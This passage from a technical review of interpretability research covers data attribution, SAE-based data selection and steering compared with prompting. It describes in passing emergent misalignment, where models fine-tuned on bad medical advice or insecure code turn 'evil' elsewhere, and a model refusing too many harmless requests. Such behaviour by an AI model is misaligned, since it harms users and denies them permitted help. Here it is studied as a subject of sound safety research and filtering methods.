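Removing the sample corresponds to setting ε to −1/N.

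For example, suppose a model consists of one number θ, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each sample z, so that training sets θ to the samples' average. If the samples are 0, 0, 0 and 4, θ is 1, H is 1, and the influence of the last sample on θ is 3. The formula predicts that removing this sample would lower θ by 3/4, to 0.25, but θ would actually fall to 0. The estimated change is 75% of the true change here and would be 99.9% with 1,000 samples.

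Language models are a harder case. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of a large model partway through training. H also has about 281 trillion entries for a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix.

An approximation called EK-FAC makes the calculation feasible. It treats each weight matrix separately and assumes that the matrix's inputs x are independent of the gradients g at its outputs. Then

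H ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[x xᵀ] and S = E[g gᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of A multiplies a full copy of S. A and S have only 16.8 million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of A ⊗ S. EK-FAC keeps the directions of curvature from this approximation but re-estimates the amount of curvature along each one from the gradients of individual samples.

### Influence on a single unit

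Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted this calculation to one unit of a model. They made two changes. They included only the unit's own weights, and they replaced the test loss with a measure of how well the unit does its job, f_u:

influence of z on unit u = −∇_u f_uᵀ H_u⁻¹ ∇_u L(z)

Here ∇_u is the gradient with respect to the unit's weights, and H_u covers only those weights. A positive score means that training more on z should improve the unit.

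Their main test case was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Marla Quint" and later "Marla" again, an induction head makes "Quint" more likely as the next token. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used sequences of random tokens with repeats and calculated how much the head directly raised the score of the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. They used random tokens so that a head couldn't succeed by memorising common phrases. They also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

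The calculation leaves out indirect effects. An induction head may rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a text could help the induction head by improving the earlier head and still get a low score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that adding up influence along the whole path would make the scores noisy.

### Retraining with and without the influential text

High influence scores are only predictions, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They kept the original data order, settings and random seeds. For each model, they scored every training sample from the period when the head formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 samples and selected the 100,000 with the highest influence.

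They then either deleted the selected samples, by ignoring their gradients, or inserted extra copies. Deleting at most about 10% of the samples delayed or weakened the formation of both kinds of head, and duplicating high-influence samples sped it up. Deleting or inserting the same number of random samples had almost no effect. For the previous-token head in the largest model, they deleted only 10,000 of 716,800 samples, or 1.4%.

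However, the models ended with similar head scores whether Chen and colleagues had deleted or duplicated the samples, so the selected text affected how fast the heads formed much more than whether they formed. This is good evidence that the text helped the heads form, but that they did not need it.

Other results support this account. High-influence samples were spread evenly through training instead of clustering in the period when the head's induction score rose sharply. Samples from earlier or later stages also worked when moved into that period, and the score kept rising when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in it.

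The experiment doesn't show whether induction heads would form without any repetitive text. The top 10% of samples accounted for at most half of the total positive influence, so deleting them left plenty of other text that could have the same effect. Testing this would require removing nearly all repetition from the training data.

Chen and colleagues found that the samples selected by influence had a larger effect than control samples with matching repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy and subject domain. This suggests that the repeated phrases alone do not explain the effect.

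Samples selected for one induction head also sped up or slowed down the development of the others, and their influence scores for induction heads were about ten times as high as for most other heads. In the 160M model, intervening on the data lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose. Tracking a single head can therefore exaggerate how much the model has changed, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

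### What the influential text looks like

Much of the highest-ranked text was highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database rows and a meaningless string of repeated "Aczg". This suggests that text of little value to a human reader can still help form a useful mechanism.

To design new training data, Chen and colleagues gave the 2,000 most influential samples from the 14M model to a large language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate more text with those patterns. Adding the generated text during training raised induction scores by 10% to 16% across the four models. In the 160M model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558. Patterns taken from the 160M model itself raised it only to 0.521, so a small model can be good enough for finding the patterns. A useful comparison would be text from a program that repeats random strings, since writing one requires no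 influence scores.

They also scored training data for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively. They only inspected the top samples and did not retrain these models. The samples were less literally repetitive than those for the small models, and included alphabetical word lists and tables of monthly figures. They look like plausible influences on the heads, but nobody has tested whether they have an effect.

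The evidence for SAE features is weaker still. For a LaTeX feature in Pythia-70M, the top-ranked samples contained LaTeX, but a method that only found text that activates the feature would give the same result. Chen and colleagues' suggested settings for SAE features also treat the SAE's encoder and decoder weights as the unit's weights, but training the language model never changes those weights.

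### Whether induction heads cause in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict what comes next. Chen and colleagues measured it as

loss at the 500th token − average loss over the first 50 tokens

A more negative number means the model gains more from the earlier text. Duplicating data to make induction heads form sooner also improved in-context learning, and delaying the heads made it worse. The researchers call this direct causal evidence for an older hypothesis that induction heads enable in-context learning.

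But the experiment changed the training data, which can affect every part of the model. Repetitive text might improve induction heads and, through some other mechanism, in-context learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there could be hidden common causes. Ablating the induction heads in the model trained on duplicated data would be a better test, because the gain in in-context learning should disappear if the heads were responsible. Chen and colleagues did ablate a head on a synthetic copying task, where its contribution changed in line with its induction score, but this shows only that the head copies tokens.

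### Which step of FineScope helps

Other researchers use features to choose data for training a model, without asking which data formed the features. Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FineScope*, combined this with pruning to produce smaller models for particular subjects. Their method has five steps:

1. Write about ten example questions on the subject.
2. Train SAEs on the model's activations. To save computation, use only the 128 activations in each layer that are most sensitive to changes in the input.
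3. Score each text in a large collection by its highest cosine similarity to any of the examples, comparing their SAE features. Keep the highest-scoring texts, about 2,100 to 2,400 per subject.
4. Use gradients on the selected texts to decide which parts of the model matter least, and remove about 30% of the parameters.
5. Fine-tune the pruned model with LoRA on versions of the selected texts that the unpruned model has rewritten.

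They tested the result on MMLU questions from each subject area. Changing one step at a time shows where the benefit comes from. These are the results for the pruned version of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | STEM | Social sciences | Humanities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineScope | 31.1% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| Pruning guided by general book text | 28.6% | 33.2% | 31.0% |
| Texts chosen with a sentence-embedding model | 29.9% | 35.0% | 35.4% |
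| Texts chosen with BERT embeddings | 29.0% | 34.2% | 34.5% |

Pruning with data from the right subject added 2.5 to 5.5 points. Having the unpruned model rewrite the texts added roughly 0.6 to 3.4 points. Choosing texts with SAE features instead of a modern sentence-embedding model added only 1.1 to 1.3 points.

Even that gain may not come from the SAE. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained SAEs on the largest activations instead of the most sensitive ones, the selected texts worked slightly worse than those chosen with BERT. Comparing texts by the 128 most sensitive activations, without an SAE, would show whether the SAE helps.

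The choice of fine-tuning data also mattered less than the headline results suggest. The pruned Vicuna fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, scored 35.4% in social sciences and 36.1% in humanities, both less than a percentage point below FineScope. The paper's average gain of 3.8% over Alpaca seems to be relative, not in percentage points. FineScope's advantage over Alpaca was much larger on maths problems, but most of it came from using maths data rather than from FineScope's selection of that data. On counting and probability, the pruned Llama 3.1 scored 9.1% with Alpaca, 18.3% with the full maths dataset and 19.3% with FineScope's selection.

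The random control is hard to interpret. The paper describes it as fine-tuning on the same amount of randomly selected data, but its results table marks those models as not fine-tuned. In this condition, the pruned Vicuna scored about 20% to 21% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to give usable answers.

### Choosing varied data

FineScope selects texts that resemble a few examples, whereas Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, selected for variety. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B and used it to select instructions for fine-tuning other models. Their greedy method goes through the instructions from longest to shortest and keeps each one that activates a feature not yet covered. A second method keeps an instruction if its features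 include less than 80% of those already covered.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on selections from two datasets and tested how often it followed instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword three times:

| Data selected | Longest instructions | Embedding similarity | SAE, greedy | SAE, overlap limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 18.3% | 21.6% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
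| Alpaca, 3,000 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| Alpaca, 5,000 | 27.4% | 27.2% | 27.0% | 29.0% |
| WizardLM, 1,000 | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.8% |
| WizardLM, 3,000 | 28.3% | 28.5% | 34.8% | 29.8% |
| WizardLM, 5,000 | 31.6% | 30.5% | 32.0% | 33.5% |

The overlap limit beat embedding similarity in all six rows, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. In a separate test of which answers a judge preferred, the greedy method won 22.8% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 9.6% for embedding similarity. The main comparisons don't include random selection.

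Length may explain part of the gain. Both SAE methods consider the longest instructions first, and Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and the number of features it activates. Simply taking the longest instructions did best with 3,000 examples from Alpaca.

As printed, the overlap limit would soon let almost every instruction pass, because one instruction can activate only so many features while the set of covered features keeps growing. The method would then select nearly the same data as taking the longest instructions, yet the two differ by 5.2 points in the first row of the table. Either the code differs from the printed rule or gaps of several points in this table can be noise.

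SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so the selected data might depend on which SAE the researchers used. Yang and colleagues tried the greedy method with an SAE for a different model, Gemma. It did slightly worse with 1,000 Alpaca examples and slightly better with 3,000. The method may therefore work even if no particular feature is reproducible, as long as the features together distinguish different kinds of text.

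### Whether activity can stand in for influence

FineScope and Yang and colleagues select text by which features are active on it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested whether this works as well as estimating influence. They started with a direction v in a model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". Their main method, Concept Influence, puts the activation along v into the influence formula in place of the test loss. A much simpler method, the vector filter, scores each training example by

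score(z) = v·a(z)

where a(z) is the model's activation on the example. They show that the filter is a rough approximation of Concept Influence, which one reaches by replacing the Hessian and other matrices with the identity and then ignoring what the model would have written by itself. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the filter and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian.

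They tested both on datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in other areas. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistakes in maths. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and had a language model rate how evil its answers were.

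Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The filter worked well for medical advice and opinions, where the harmful examples resemble the behaviour in the test. On maths mistakes, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Wrong sums don't resemble evil behaviour, so activity along an "evil" direction poorly predicts whether training on them will make the model worse.

The filter did best on a real set of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the data raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. But training on less data generally kept the evil score lower, so the filtered 5% should be compared with a random 5%. Kowal and colleagues discuss only comparisons with the full dataset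 and other attribution methods.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, combined SAE features with influence estimates to study when Llama 3.2 3B refuses requests. They fitted a linear model that predicts refusal from 75 features, then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the linear model's coefficients. They flagged an example as suspect if it mainly affected features unrelated to its content. Fine-tuning on all 200 examples gave 79.5% accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Removing the suspect examples automatically gave 80.0%, and removing only those that a person had also judged unsuitable gave 84.0%.

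The larger gain is nine of 200 test prompts, from one training run. The linear model was also a weak predictor. Its accuracy was 69.6% on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, while always making the more common prediction would score 68.0%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test removing an equal number of random examples. This control matters because fine-tuning on all the examples made the model refuse too many harmless requests, so removing almost any of the refusal examples might have helped.

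## When interpretable features fail to control behaviour

A feature can track a property of a text almost perfectly and still give poor control over how the model responds to that property. Researchers get better control when they choose features by their effect on the output instead of by the text that activates them, but a written instruction usually works better still.

### Four tests for a control handle

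A part of a model is a good control handle if adjusting it passes four tests:

1. The intended behaviour changes.
2. The change in behaviour is in proportion to the adjustment.
3. Little else changes.
4. The adjustment works better than the same adjustment to random parts, and better than a plain prompt.

Steering is convenient for these tests because the experimenter can vary its strength freely. It also has to work across individual prompts, not just on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of steering varied between prompts and sometimes opposed the intended direction. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests whether a method controls the model, preserves its abilities and still works under stress, using one fixed setting throughout. Retuning the strength for each situation could make a method look more reliable than it would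 be in use.

Testing a feature at only one strength can't show whether its effect is proportional. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at the highest setting there were none. At half that setting, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A feature in Gemma-2-2B switched that model more cleanly, from disclaimers to speaking as "we".

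### Why detecting a property differs from driving the output

Whether a feature detects a property depends on how its activation varies with the input. Whether it drives the output depends on what later layers do with it. If an experimenter adds a small amount α of direction d to the activations, the output F changes by about

α · d·∇F

where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. Measuring when a feature is active does not reveal this gradient.

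Suppose two models both compute activations a and b, which are always equal on ordinary text. The first model outputs a and the second outputs b. A probe on a works equally well in both, and nobody could tell the models apart from records of their inputs, activations and outputs on such text. But adding 1 to a alone raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a way that natural prompts never do, no score based only on natural activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of its effect. Such scores include correlations, probe coefficients and differences between class averages.

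They then ablated single SAE features in four combinations of model and SAE. Where the ablation had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe did so in only 17–35%. That is worse than guessing, probably because the probe used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active earlier in the prompt.

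In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature changed the activations much less, but raised the probability to 0.403.

The example also shows a limit of choosing features by the size of their effect. The 23rd-ranked feature made the right answer less likely, so an experimenter using it to promote "Turkish" would have to suppress it. Features with large gradients are good candidates for an intervention, but the experimenter still has to check that it has the intended effect and leaves other behaviour unchanged.

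### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which follow patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes next. For each feature, they multiplied its direction by the matrix that produces next-token scores and listed the 20 tokens it favours most. They then computed two scores:

input score = share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on its list

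output score = P(with steering) − P(without), where P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and |V| is the vocabulary size. They measured P after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

A feature in layer 8 was active on words like "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no useful effect. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength produced fluent sentences that mentioned hair.

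Few features scored highly on both measures. In the two Gemma 2 models tested, input features were mostly in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Dropping features with low output scores made steering more successful, while dropping random features did not. However, the output score is a small steering test, and this measure of success counted tokens from the same list, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

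Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built a feature for each concept directly instead of picking one from an SAE. They took sentences with two possible continuations that differ only in the concept, such as "she" and "he", and averaged the difference between them in one of three quantities:

- the activations once the word is in the text
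- the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations just before the word
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights

One study compared features based on activations and gradients on 15 tasks and ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. Activations gave the best detection. Gradients with respect to the weights, which produce a permanent edit, gave the strongest control. Gradients with respect to activations gave about twice as much control as activations themselves, although most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used all layers instead of choosing one.

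SAE features gave the weakest control of all the methods. On average, they moved the probability of the target word by 5 percentage points, at strengths that lowered the model's language-modelling score by at most 1%.

The comparison favours gradients in two ways. A gradient points in the direction that changes the target word's probability fastest, and the test measured that same probability. The activation method also learned from text that already contained the word, while the intervention took place before the model produced it. Choosing SAE features by their activations before the word raised their effect from 5 points to 7.5, so timing accounts for only part of the gap. The study looked only at the next token, so it did not test whether gradient-based features also control longer passages.

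### The triage study

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability methods could correct a model's mistakes in medical triage. They used 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a hazard such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. A doctor wrote 200 as test cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

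Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUC (also called AUROC) of 98.2%, where 50% is chance. Basu and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, and tried to close it in several ways:

- **Concept steering.** This used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts. The researchers set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to fixed values. Steerling had caught 47 of the 132 hazards written by the doctor and missed 85.
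- **SAE steering.** They trained an SAE on layer 14 of Qwen and held the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level in the cases Qwen had caught.
- **Vector steering.** They subtracted Qwen's average activations on missed hazards from those on caught hazards, and added a multiple of the difference at layer 23.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- |
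| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
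| Qwen, vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The vector at strength 10 gave the best result, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could run a matched random control. At strength 5, the vector corrected 10 more cases than it spoiled, while the random direction spoiled 6 more than it corrected. This difference is fairly good evidence that the direction matters.

The Qwen result is weaker evidence of useful control. The researchers built the vector from the same cases they tested it on, and they don't report its effect on the 256 harmless messages. A vector that made Qwen call every message urgent would also correct misses. They tried a safety-focused prompt only on Steerling, so the vector can't be compared with a prompt on Qwen.

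The concept results may mostly reflect chance. The best setting suppressed the hazard concepts, which should have made detection worse if those concepts drove it. Nearly all concept activations were already close to zero, so setting a few to zero should have changed little.

Steerling's baseline answers were randomly sampled, and the study mentions switching to deterministic answers only for the methods used on Qwen. If every answer were an independent draw with a 36% chance of catching the hazard, running the model again would correct 36% of misses and spoil 64% of correct detections. Intervening on random concepts corrected 31% and spoiled 62%. A second run with no intervention would have shown how many answers change by chance.

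### Why the SAE result says little about SAEs

The SAE in the triage study was poor. It was trained on only 62,662 tokens, about an eightieth of the smallest training set that Ghosh and colleagues tried, and even that set produced features that mostly differed from those of a full training run. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is hardly sparse. Nearly a quarter of the features, 3,695, were significantly associated with hazards, so that association is weak evidence of what a feature does.

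The exact zeros are also suspicious. The method replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and a poor reconstruction should have changed at least a few answers even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but did not measure this. Alternatively, the edit may never have taken effect.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features in small models, reports a similar problem. One of its steering tests returned an effect of exactly 0.0 because the code pushed a feature in the wrong direction, into a range where the output could not change. Checking whether Qwen's activations and next-token probabilities changed at all would distinguish between these explanations.

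### How large the gap in triage is

The gap between the probe and Qwen's answers is probably smaller than it looks. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, so a probe that detected only whether the doctor wrote a message would have an AUROC of about 83%. The reported 98.2% was calculated on the doctor's messages and the others together, so some of it may come from writing style.

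The researchers also counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". This rule missed equivalent advice, such as telling the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a broader list of phrases, Qwen caught 105 hazards instead of 65, so about half of its 79 misses may not have been misses. Some of the corrections could likewise be only changes in wording.

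Even with the broader list, Qwen missed 39 hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag such cases for human review, which only requires detecting them.

### Steering compared with prompts and simple baselines

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

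score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that gets zero on any of the three gets zero overall, so forcing a concept into nonsense earns nothing. These are the averages across the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
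| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Prompting scores rose with model size, from about 0.7 to 1.07, while SAE steering scores stayed about the same.

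The SAE features may have done badly partly because of their labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of the features. These descriptions are based on text that activates the features, and they often describe single words. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B using only features with an output score of at least 0.1, steering scores rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

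The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the original paper's lower scores. In the later paper's own runs, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, so an engineer who needed one of those concepts would have to use another method. Prompting scored over 1.07 at both layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 matches per site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting. Most of the gain remained without a filter based on Arad and colleagues' output score, so features chosen by their activations did steer well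 in this case.

However, the LoRA score comes from the original concepts. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, which suggests that a topic like "baseball" is easier to steer towards than a typical automatically generated label. Running LoRA on the new concepts would make the comparison fair.

Optimising the intervention also helps. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used gradients to adjust sparse features so that answers matched one of six levels of thinking, from "remember" to "create". For the "understand" level, this method scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for steering with a difference between average activations. Similar optimisation without sparse features scored 0.907, so most of the improvement came from the optimisation.

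More interpretable SAEs tend to be somewhat better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation of about 0.30 (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs is therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was weaker, and sometimes reversed, for SAEs with many features active at once.

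### Turning features into weight edits

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used SAE features to make permanent weight edits to image classifiers. The edits had large effects on the chosen class and small effects elsewhere. The classifiers were ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The main tests used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and further tests of ResNet-18 used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

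The SAE describes the last activations before the classifier's final layer. If w_ij is the weight from activation j to class i, the edit is

w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 ± α·|c_j|)

where c_j is how strongly the chosen feature's direction involves activation j, and α is the strength. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign enhances it. With α = 1 and |c_j| = 0.5, suppression halves a weight and enhancement multiplies it by 1.5.

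Suppressing the main "church" feature in ResNet-18 cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. Ten SAEs that started from different random weights gave similar results. On CIFAR-100, where classes shared more features, side effects were larger but still limited.

Flovik also estimated the strength needed to cancel a class's score on a given image. If x_j is the value of activation j, then

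α_crit ≈ Σ_j w_ij·x_j / Σ_j |c_j|·w_ij·x_j

This estimate is only a lower bound, because the edit can't reduce a weight below zero. Suppose two activations contribute 3 and 1 to the score, with |c_j| of 0.5 and 0.1. The estimate is 4/(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1) = 2.5. At α = 2.5, the first contribution is zero but the second is still 0.75, and the score doesn't reach zero until α = 10. The estimate was reasonable for ResNet-18 but poor for the vision transformer.

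Accuracy on churches stayed steady and then dropped sharply, rather than falling in proportion to α, because a class's score can fall a long way before another class overtakes it. Someone who wanted to reduce a behaviour slightly would do better to measure the scores than the final answers.

Suppressing a class is also easy at the final layer, where each class has its own score. A version of ROME and ordinary steering with the same SAE feature both did about as well. Lowering the constant that the final layer adds to the "church" score could stop the model from answering "church" without any SAE.

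A feature for towers is a better demonstration, because two classes share it. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall columns, but hardly affected churches. Adjusting whole classes would not have revealed this difference. The main experiments do not compare the chosen features with random ones, so it is still unclear how much the choice matters.

### Why control fails

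Steering can fail because the chosen feature tracks the text without affecting the output, or because it covers only part of a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour was not the best way to select them for steering. Features whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so adding them could recover a concept that the SAE had split across features. A gradient estimate followed by a small steering test can rule out many bad candidates with little compute.

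Edits can fail because the SAE has not learned useful directions, in which case choosing carefully among its features won't help much. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the SAE has learned useful directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose feature directions stayed random throughout training still scored 0.57–0.62 on a test of causal editing. An SAE with random directions is therefore a useful control for any editing result.

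**Redundancy.** The classifier still recognised churches without the tower feature, probably because it could also use steeples and stained glass. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar effect with three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left Qwen's recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholder text.

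The control experiment used random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the particular combination of features mattered.

**Compensation by later layers.** Later layers can compensate for an edit by changing what they do, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do when the main heads are missing. This differs from redundancy, where other parts were already doing the same job before the edit. An experimenter can detect compensation by measuring how far the edited activations differ from the originals at the edited layer and each later one. A difference that starts large and shrinks before the output suggests compensation, while no difference at the edited layer points to a bug.

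In *AxBench*, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions, whichever method was used. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in products than in research.

The usual automatic checks, which test for repeated loops and abnormal lengths, can miss this damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where these checks detected no breakdown, although the variety of words in the answers had fallen to a third of normal. When they screened 50 features for coherent changes of style, they found no new ones, because the strengths that changed the style had already degraded the text.
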